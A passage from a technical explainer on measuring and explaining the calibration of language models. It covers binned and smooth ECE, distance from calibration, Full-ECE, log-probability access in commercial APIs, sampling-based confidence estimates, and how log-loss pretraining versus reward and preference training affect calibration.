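|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 0.65 | | **0.080** |

The ECE is 0.08, and more than half of it comes from the bin with the highest confidence. To show the gap in each bin, researchers often plot accuracy against confidence in a *reliability diagram*, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The bins can have equal width or contain equal numbers of predictions. With equal widths, a few bins are often nearly empty, because a model's confidences may cluster near 1.

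Wide bins can hide errors. If the accuracy in the first bin were 0.60 instead of 0.50, the gap would still be 0.05 and the ECE would still be 0.08, but the model would be underconfident in that bin and overconfident in the others. Merging all three bins would then give an average confidence of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.69, for an ECE of only 0.04. Merging bins never raises the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel and errors in the same direction add up as before.

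Narrow bins have the opposite problem. The accuracy in a small bin differs from the true rate by chance, and the ECE counts every difference as a positive error. If a perfectly calibrated model has confidences close to $c$, and we split $n$ predictions evenly into $M$ bins, its ECE will on average be about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)\,M}{n}}.$$

For $c = 0.7$, this gives the following scores for a model whose true error is zero.

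| Predictions | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

A score of 0.04 on 1,000 questions may therefore be entirely noise, and two models tested on different numbers of questions are hard to compare. We can estimate the noise for any test by simulation. We keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each prediction right or wrong using its confidence as the probability of being right, calculate the ECE, and repeat this many times. In the example with three bins, a calibrated model would score about 0.017 on average, so the observed 0.08 is a real error. Noise is a smaller problem in tests of next-token predictions, since a modest collection of text supplies millions of predictions.

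### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, a small change in the forecasts or the bins can change the ECE abruptly. In the earlier example, it rains on odd days and never on even days, so a forecaster who announces 50% every day is calibrated. A forecaster who announces 49% on odd days and 51% on even days makes almost the same forecasts, but it always rains after the 49% forecasts and never after the 51% ones. This forecaster's ECE is 0.51 if a bin boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts, and 0 if a single bin from 45% to 55% contains both.

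*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a more stable standard for predictions of yes-or-no events, which include whether the top answer is right. The *distance from calibration* of a predictor $f$ is its average difference from the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor:

$$\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x) - g(x)\rvert.$$

The forecaster above is at most 0.01 from calibration, because the constant forecast of 50% is calibrated and differs from the forecaster's by one percentage point each day.

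A record of forecasts and outcomes does not always determine this distance. Suppose a forecaster announces 40% on half of the days and 60% on the other half, and it rains on half of the days in each group. If nothing distinguishes the days within a group, the nearest calibrated forecast is a constant 50%, at a distance of 0.1. But if the available weather data reveals which days are wet, we can relabel a tenth of the 40% days, all of them wet, as 60%, and the same number of dry days from the other group as 40%. It then rains on 40% of the days labeled 40% and 60% of the days labeled 60%. We changed a tenth of the forecasts by 0.2 each, so this calibrated forecast is only 0.02 away.

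The two cases produce identical records. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that, in general, no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can distinguish a distance of at least $\eta$ from one of at most $2\eta^2$. The distances in the example, 0.1 and 0.02, correspond to $\eta = 0.1$.

Knowing the inputs helps in principle, but *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. We can approximate the distance efficiently if we know the true probabilities of the outcomes. If we have to estimate it from samples, the number of samples required grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, and a language model has astronomically many possible inputs.

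A practical substitute is the *smooth calibration error*, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* shows is within a constant factor of the smallest distance consistent with the record. It is the largest possible average of each prediction's error, $y - f$, times a weight $w(f)$, where the weight stays between −1 and 1 and changes by no more than the prediction does. Between predictions of 49% and 51%, the weight can change by at most 0.02, so the large errors of opposite sign nearly cancel and the result is about 0.005.

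### Smooth ECE

*Smooth ECE*, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, keeps the form of the ECE but replaces bins with a moving average. If $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left\lvert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right\rvert dt.$$

Here $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on $c_i$. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains that the curve reflects at 0 and 1, so no weight falls outside that range. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, which tends to lower the score. The method sets $\sigma$ to the value at which the score equals $\sigma$, so the user does not choose it, and finds this value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

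The smooth ECE is about 0.064 for the forecasts of 49% and 51%, while the binned ECE is either 0 or 0.51. Moving the forecasts to 49.9% and 50.1% lowers the smooth ECE to about 0.020, so it approaches zero as the forecaster approaches calibration. In the example of 1,000 predictions, the smooth ECE equals the ordinary ECE of 0.08 if every prediction has exactly the confidence shown, because the model is overconfident at every level and no errors cancel each other.

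Smooth ECE and the distance from calibration are on different scales. When the forecasts moved ten times closer to 50%, smooth ECE fell only by a factor of about three. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that it is still a *consistent* measure as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* defines the term, meaning that each quantity is small when the other is small enough. Nakkiran and colleagues used smooth ECE to measure the calibration of answers grouped by meaning.

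*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths differently, by adding random noise to the model's logit before calculating the ECE. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$, where $n$ is the number of predictions and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. Doubling the noise therefore improves precision as much as doubling the number of predictions, but it also blurs differences between nearby confidences.

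### Pooling all tokens

The ECE of the top token ignores the rest of the distribution, even though a model that samples its text often writes other tokens. A classwise version calculates an ECE for each token and averages them, but most tokens are too rare for a reliable estimate. In *Full-ECE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences and another 41% appeared at most ten times.

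They therefore proposed putting the probabilities of all tokens into the same bins. We draw a token from the model's distribution and check whether it matches the token that came next. Under their definition, the model is calibrated if drawn tokens to which it gave probability $q$ match a fraction $q$ of the time.

*Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) pooled the classes of a classifier and gave each of the $n \times K$ probabilities equal weight, where $K$ is the number of classes. Over a large vocabulary, equal weighting makes every model look well calibrated. In any one context, the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the token that came next, 0 for the others) add up to at most 2, because the probabilities and the outcomes each sum to one. Averaging over $V$ tokens therefore limits the calibration error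 to $2/V$, which is 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 100,000.

Liu and colleagues avoid this limit, but their definition and their formula for calculating the score do so differently. The definition weights each token by its probability, since it concerns tokens drawn from the model. The formula counts all tokens equally but divides by the number of contexts $N$ instead of by $N \times V$:

$$\text{Full-ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lvert \sum_{(i,k)\,\in\,\text{bin } m} \bigl(\mathbb{1}[y_i = k] - p_i^{(k)}\bigr)\right\rvert.$$

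Its maximum is 2, and it gives rare tokens much more weight than the definition does. To compare the versions, suppose the weather model's distribution at temperature 1 gives the true frequencies, and we test the same model at temperature 0.5.

| Measure | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of the top token | 0.22 | 1 |
| All tokens, equal weight | 0.11 | 2/V = 0.5 |
| All tokens, weighted by probability | 0.21 | 1 |
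| All tokens, Full-ECE formula | 0.44 | 2 |

A reader who sees "Full-ECE = 0.2" needs to know which of the last two rows it refers to.

Because the probabilities sum to one, the formula also gives zero if there is only one bin, however bad the model is. The same can happen with ten equal-width bins. Suppose 100 tokens are equally likely to come next, and the model gives each of them 0.006 and each of 100 impossible tokens 0.004. All these probabilities fall into the lowest bin, where the predicted and observed totals are both 1, so the context adds nothing to the score. With bins narrow enough to separate 0.004 from 0.006, it would add 0.8.

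Liu and colleagues tested how much Full-ECE depends on the number of bins, using seven settings from 5 to 500 on models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its standard deviation across the settings was about 8% of its average for both models, compared with 41% and 45% for the classwise ECE. Overestimates and underestimates apparently did not cancel severely within wide bins in these models, at least for probabilities above about 0.002, the width of the narrowest bins. Full-ECE also fell steadily during the training of Baichuan 2 7B, an open Chinese model. Neither result shows that Full-ECE detects miscalibration of a known size. Testing that would require artificial text with known probabilities.

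The term *full calibration* has two meanings in the literature. Liu and colleagues use it for the pooled condition, while Nakkiran and colleagues use it for calibration of the whole distribution, which is canonical calibration. The pooled condition is much weaker. A forecaster who always predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) satisfies it when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because the two outcomes assigned probability 0.4 occur 40% of the time on average. The same forecaster is neither classwise nor canonically calibrated.

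### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read all $V$ logits and calculate any of these measures. In late 2026, the main commercial providers show much less.

OpenAI's API can return the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each step, but not for every model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off. They can switch it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

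Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). An older version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explained how to request them for up to 20 tokens, but Google Cloud has since removed that part of the page. When a user asked on a Google forum whether the lack of log-probabilities in the newest Gemini models was a bug, a reply described it as intended for all Gemini 3 models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

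Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through an interface modelled on OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* specifies that this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns an empty field in their place.

The top 20 log-probabilities are enough for some measurements, but Full-ECE needs the whole distribution. The top 20 include the top token's confidence and limit the probability of any token outside the list. If the 20 tokens have a total probability of 0.97 and the least likely has 0.002, an answer letter outside the list has at most 0.002, and all missing tokens together have 0.03.

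For a model that reasons before answering, even complete log-probabilities would not directly give the confidence in its answer. The probability of "B" after a page of reasoning depends on that page, and it may be close to 1 even if another attempt would have ended in "C". The overall probability of "B" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and we can estimate it by asking the question many times.

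### Estimates from repeated samples

If an answer has probability $p$ and we draw $s$ independent responses, its share of the responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/s}$. For $p = 0.7$ and 50 responses, this is $\sqrt{0.21/50}$, or about 0.065, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.83. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 525 responses per question.

This noise can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives its top answer a true probability of 0.7 on every question and is right 70% of the time. With 50 responses per question, the observed share of responses giving that answer will vary around 0.7. The model will appear overconfident on questions where the share is 0.8 and underconfident where it is 0.6, although its accuracy is 70% in both groups. With narrow bins, the ECE would be about 0.05. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because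 the error comes from having only 50 responses per question.

The largest observed share also tends to be too high, because we choose the answer that happened to appear most often. If two answers each have probability 0.5, the larger share in 50 responses averages about 0.56. With ten equally likely answers, it averages about 0.17, although the true probability is 0.10. The bias is negligible when one answer is much more likely than the others. Where the bias matters, we can use half of the responses to choose the answer and the other half to estimate its probability. This removes the bias but, for a true probability of 0.7, raises the standard error from 0.065 to 0.092.

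The sampling settings affect what the shares estimate. Only temperature 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. For Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's OpenAI-style interface rejects temperatures below 1 and treats those above 1 as 1, so users can only sample at temperature 1. The interface also returns one response per request and fixes the nucleus sampling threshold at 0.99, which removes the least likely tokens at each step. Google Cloud ignores custom temperatures for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Users of these services can measure the calibration of the answers they receive, but those answers may not follow the softmax distribution exactly.

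### Reporting the result

A calibration score should be reported with a confidence interval. One common method is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. For next-token predictions, we should draw whole documents, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. In the example of 1,000 predictions, the 95% interval for the ECE of 0.08 is about 0.05 to 0.11. Resampling adds noise, so bootstrap values of the ECE tend to be too high, which is another reason to report the score that a calibrated model would get on the same test.

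Discarding information can also improve the ECE. If we replaced all 1,000 confidences in the example with the overall accuracy, 0.65, the ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0. But the Brier score would worsen from 0.220 to 0.228, and the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones would fall from 0.65 to chance level, 0.5.

Plots can leave out the same information. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) compared ways of correcting image classifiers and found that two were hard to compare using smooth ECE plots because the plots did not show sharpness, which is closely related to refinement. Log loss reflects both calibration and refinement, so reporting it alongside the calibration score helps reveal what that score leaves out.

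A short protocol covers these points:

1. Name the event and the rule for deciding whether it occurred. If a program groups answers by meaning, identify the program.
2. Describe the data: the source and number of questions, the exact prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, and whether the model reasons before it answers.
3. Choose the estimator before seeing the results. State the number and type of bins or use smooth ECE, and say whether the confidences come from log-probabilities or from samples, and how many samples.
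4. Give a 95% interval and the average score of a simulated calibrated model on the same questions.
5. Report accuracy, AUROC, and the Brier score or log loss beside the calibration error, with a reliability diagram that shows how many predictions lie at each level of confidence.

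## Why training with log loss tends to calibrate a model, and when it does not

Pretraining only lowers the log loss of the next token, yet it often produces well-calibrated base models, even though it never compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Miscalibration raises the log loss, so pretraining tends to remove it wherever the model can easily change its predictions. Training on rewards does not tend to remove miscalibration.

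### Two parts of the log loss

Take all the contexts for which a model returns the same distribution $p$, and let $c$ be the distribution of the tokens that actually follow them. The average log loss in this group is $-\sum_i c_i\log p_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i c_i\log c_i$ splits it into two parts:

$$-\sum_i c_i\log p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i c_i\log c_i}_{\text{refinement}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i c_i\log\frac{c_i}{p_i}}_{\text{calibration}}.$$

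The refinement part is the entropy of the observed distribution. It is low when the model separates contexts that continue differently. The calibration part is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the observed and predicted distributions, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Its average over all groups is zero exactly when the model is canonically calibrated.

Any miscalibration therefore raises the log loss, but better refinement can lower it by more. The earlier example, in which sun and rain swap probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 between two contexts, shows this.

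| Model | Refinement | Calibration | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distribution in both contexts | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Lowest loss with one hidden number | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Exact distributions, two hidden numbers | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

When a model has one hidden number, minimizing log loss increases its calibration loss by 0.05 but reduces its refinement loss by 0.31. A model with two hidden numbers can minimize log loss without this tradeoff.

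### What the output layer guarantees

Suppose the output layer also adds a *bias* $b_i$ to each logit, so that $z_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i$. The gradient for this logit is, as before, $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ came next and 0 otherwise. Raising $b_i$ raises the logit equally in every context, and raising entry $j$ of $w_i$ raises it in proportion to the hidden number $h_j$. When the loss is as low as this layer can make it, neither change helps, so for every token $i$ and every $j$,

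$$\mathbb{E}[p_i - y_i] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[(p_i - y_i)\,h_j] = 0.$$

The first condition means that each token's average predicted probability equals its overall frequency. If "the" makes up 4% of the text, its predicted probability averages 4%. The second condition means that the errors are uncorrelated with every hidden number. If some $h_j$ were 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere, each token's average predicted probability would also equal its frequency within French text.

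The model with one hidden number, which gave snow twice its true frequency, did not meet the first condition because it had no bias. With a bias, it could match the true frequencies in both contexts exactly.

For Gemma 2 2B, an output layer with biases would have to satisfy about 590 million such equations. They hold only on the training text, and only approximately if training stops early or penalises large weights. Even if they held exactly, they would not ensure calibration. For the probability of token $i$ to be calibrated, we need

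$$\mathbb{E}[(p_i - y_i)\,g(p_i)] = 0$$

for *every* function $g$ of that probability, whereas the output layer only balances the errors against a constant and the hidden numbers.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a yes-or-no event that happens in half of the cases. A measurement $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3 when the event happens, and between −3 and 1 when it does not. So the event never happens when $x$ is below −1, happens half the time when $x$ is between −1 and 1, and always happens when $x$ is above 1. *Logistic regression*, a softmax over two outcomes with $x$ as its only hidden number, has its lowest log loss when the logit is about $1.45x$.

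| $x$ | Predicted probability | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both output-layer conditions hold here. The predictions average 0.5, the event's overall frequency, and predictions that are too high for inputs just below 1 offset those that are too low for inputs above 1. The logistic regression is still badly miscalibrated. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the logistic regression.

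### When no simple adjustment lowers the loss

Replacing each of these predictions with its observed frequency would cut the loss from 0.42 to 0.35. Logistic regression cannot do this, because its logit has to be a straight line in $x$.

Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of the event when that forecast was made removes exactly the calibration part of the loss. A forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts lowers its loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for every *strictly proper* loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

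Some relabellings jump abruptly from one forecast to the next, and a neural network may be unable to imitate them. The main theorem therefore considers gentler adjustments. Each one adds to the logit an amount that depends only on the logit, changes no faster than the logit does and stays between −4 and 4. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in log loss that any such adjustment achieves, and let $e$ be a version of the smooth calibration error whose weights depend on the logit instead of the probability. For a yes-or-no event,

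$$2e^2 \;\le\; G \;\le\; 4e.$$

The ordinary smooth calibration error is at most $e$. For instance, if no gentle adjustment lowers the log loss by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The upper bound gives the converse, that no such adjustment lowers the log loss of a nearly calibrated model by much.

Błasiok and colleagues give mostly informal reasons to expect that gently adjusting a trained network's outputs would not lower its loss much. A deep network can represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so developers who wanted a lower loss would probably have found the gain already by enlarging the network or training it for longer. They prove one version of the argument for the squared loss. Suppose training finds the network that minimizes the loss plus $\lambda$ times complexity, and an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. Then no adjustment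 can lower the loss by more than $\lambda$, because the adjusted network would have had a smaller sum. This implies that the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

The loss on new cases is the one that matters for calibration. Developers trained older image classifiers repeatedly on small collections of images until the classifiers fitted the labels almost perfectly. Near-total confidence was justified on the training images, which the classifiers nearly always labeled correctly, but not on new ones. Language model pretraining uses a vast amount of text, much of it only once, so lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new text.

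### From tokens to answers

The argument so far explains calibration only for events whose probabilities the network outputs directly. Nakkiran and colleagues extended it to the meanings of whole responses, using the collapsing function described earlier to group responses by the answer they give.

The adjustment multiplies the probability of every response that gives the model's top answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The factor depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying by 0.64 and rescaling lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the average log loss on these questions by about 0.023 nats.

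Their equivalence theorem states that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated for answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected log loss. To see why, make the adjustment very small. Let $a$ be 1 if the top answer is right and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be the confidence, and let $\tau(c)$ be the logarithm of the factor. The loss then changes in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - a)\,\tau(c)].$$

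If this expression is zero for every function $\tau$, confidence must equal accuracy at each confidence level. Larger adjustments then don't reduce the loss either, because the loss is convex in the logits. The expression has the same form as the output-layer conditions, with a function of the confidence in place of a hidden number.

A language model cannot apply such a factor to whole responses because it generates one token at a time. It has to change each next-token probability according to the responses likely to follow that token. The table shows the first token of a reply about the capital of Australia, for a model whose confidence in Canberra should fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

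| First token | Probability before | Chance that the answer will be Canberra | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

To make this correction, the network needs the numbers in the third column before it writes anything. It also needs its overall confidence, 0.7, because that determines the factor. It has to predict its own likely answers, but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated for answers when it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

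Not every step of this explanation has a proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration for answers is equivalent to no adjustment of this kind lowering the log loss | Proved for any fixed grouping of responses |
| Given the chance of ending at the top answer after each token, a small circuit can make the adjustment | Proved |
| An adjustment that a small circuit can make is also easy for the model to learn | Conjectured |
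| Pretraining leaves no gain from adjustments that are easy to learn | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker statement about slightly larger networks |

The prediction also simplifies the second step, because it covers only what the model can predict before its first token. The argument applies only to confidence calibration, because canonical calibration involves so many possible adjustments that a model could not learn them all from any realistic amount of text.

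### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used two sets of math questions, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt included five solved examples, written as short answers, full sentences or step-by-step reasoning.

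The researchers estimated confidence with the sampling method described earlier, using 50 responses per question, and counted the most common answer as the model's prediction. They used up to 10,000 questions from each set and fixed the width of smooth ECE at 0.05 rather than choosing it from the data.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a sentence. The similar results for the two styles support the theory, since full sentences allow many more wordings of the same answer. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size.

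A further experiment tested this condition by adding a small set of extra weights to each of five Qwen 2.5 base models and training them so that the adapted model gave, immediately after a GSM8K question, the answers the original model would reach. Where the adapted model closely matched the original's distribution of answers, the original was also well calibrated. The match was worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration error was also high in these cases.

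This is encouraging but limited evidence for the mechanism. It covers only 15 combinations of model and style, all from one model family and one set of questions. Reasoning also differs from direct answering in other ways, any of which could produce much of the correlation.

The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because much of what people write about those topics is wrong.

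### Reasoning before the answer

A model that works through a problem usually cannot predict its result from the question alone, which is why the reasoning is useful. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected reasoning to harm calibration. As they expected, base models on both mathematical sets were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first.

Underconfidence is possible here because accuracy is measured on the most common answer, while confidence is the share of responses that give that answer. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the correct total and the other 20 contain various errors, so the confidence is 0.6. If the most common answer is right on almost every question like this, the accuracy is close to 1. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder competition problems.

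*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a different pattern in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the ECE of agreement fell from 0.521 to 0.268. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. The base models Nakkiran and colleagues studied were already well calibrated, so reasoning had little room to improve their calibration and more room to worsen it, while Gemma's agreement was a poor guide to its accuracy even before reasoning.

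In the same experiments, reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the answer's *token* probabilities. For InternVL3 9B on MathVista, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. This fits the earlier point that these probabilities depend on the reasoning already written. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of how often the model would solve the problem, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether this particular solution is right.

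### Why rewards favour certainty

Reinforcement learning changes what training asks of the distribution. If a model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the response earns an average reward $R(y)$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y).$$

The average reward is linear in the probabilities the model assigns to responses, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner of the simplex, where one response has probability 1. If one response has the highest average reward, that corner is the only maximum. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a model cannot tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Always answering A earns the most, so the model's confidence in A becomes 1 while its accuracy is 0.6.

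*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) uses this argument to explain overconfidence after training on answers that a program can check, and concludes that the optimum puts all probability on a single correct response. That holds only when a single response earns the highest reward. If several responses tie, they span a face of the simplex, and the model can divide its probability among them in any way without changing the expected reward. It still gains nothing by keeping probability on an answer that is less likely to be right.

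In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting distribution $\pi_0$. The training objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where the second sum is a KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so $R(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives the result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

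$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model is calibrated and gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, their new probabilities are in the ratio $0.6\,e^{6}$ to $0.4\,e^{4}$, or about 11 to 1.

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | A (right 60% of the time) | B (right 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
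| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 |

The penalty slows the move towards the corner but is not designed to calibrate the model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure comes from maximising expected reward and that the penalty only opposes it. Some newer methods change the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one in which the model also states a confidence, and the reward depends partly on how well that number matches the outcome.

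*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward. It trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) points out that DPO minimises a log loss, but for predicting which of two responses someone prefers. A model can predict preferences well without assigning accurate probabilities to the responses.

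### Calibration after reward and preference training

The standard early observation comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where models trained with human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) cites this work and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that calibration often deteriorates after such training.

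The formula above suggests why a single temperature can restore much of the lost calibration. With two answers, a calibrated starting model and $\beta = 1/3$, restoring an original confidence of 0.6 requires a temperature of about 2.5, and restoring 0.9 requires about 2.1. These are close enough that a temperature between them works fairly well for both. With $\beta = 0.1$, the required temperatures are further apart, at about 5.9 and 4.6.

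The Mistral 7B family allows a closer comparison because it includes a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and another with DPO added. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Many of the other post-trained models they tested were also miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

Newer tests on reasoning mostly use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way on mathematics problems, its average confidence on a set of competition questions rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and the part of the ECE from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They calculate confidence from the token probabilities of the written solution, which don't give the probability that its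 answer is right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the distribution became sharper than of how miscalibrated the answers were.

Xie and colleagues applied three methods to Qwen3 4B Instruct, using the same training data, and averaged the results over seven tasks. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the rescaled probability of the chosen label. For the other tasks, the model judged whether its own answer was correct, and confidence was the rescaled probability of "Yes".

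| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make a model's confidence less reliable, although the ECE fell with both, which they attribute to the gain in accuracy. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show how much that training harms a calibrated model. Training with log loss did repair much of the damage, raising the share of the model's confidences on TriviaQA that lay between 0.1 and 0.9 from about 6% to about 82%.

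*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ECE to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation. GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average but remained extremely overconfident. The comparison is imperfect because the GRPO models reasoned before deciding and the others did not.

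An overconfident model's probabilities can still carry information. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways. One was *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's next-token distributions at each position. Their confidence score measures how peaked the trained model's distributions are. Because this score is not a probability, the results concern ranking, not calibration.

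| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote over all solutions | Accuracy, vote over the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before it began to reason, the model trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail, with an AUROC of 0.320, which is worse than guessing. Yet it was the only one of the three newly trained models whose confidence in finished solutions helped to select correct ones. Li and colleagues also found that this model's confidence became informative only after it had committed to a line of argument, so the reliability of its confidence varies even within a single solution.

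*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used five Qwen3 models to test a possible remedy if post-training harms calibration, which is to take the confidence from the base model instead. The base models' probabilities for the reasoning models' answers were worse confidence scores than simple agreement between samples. Long chains of reasoning may be too unlike the text for which the base model is calibrated.

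### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning

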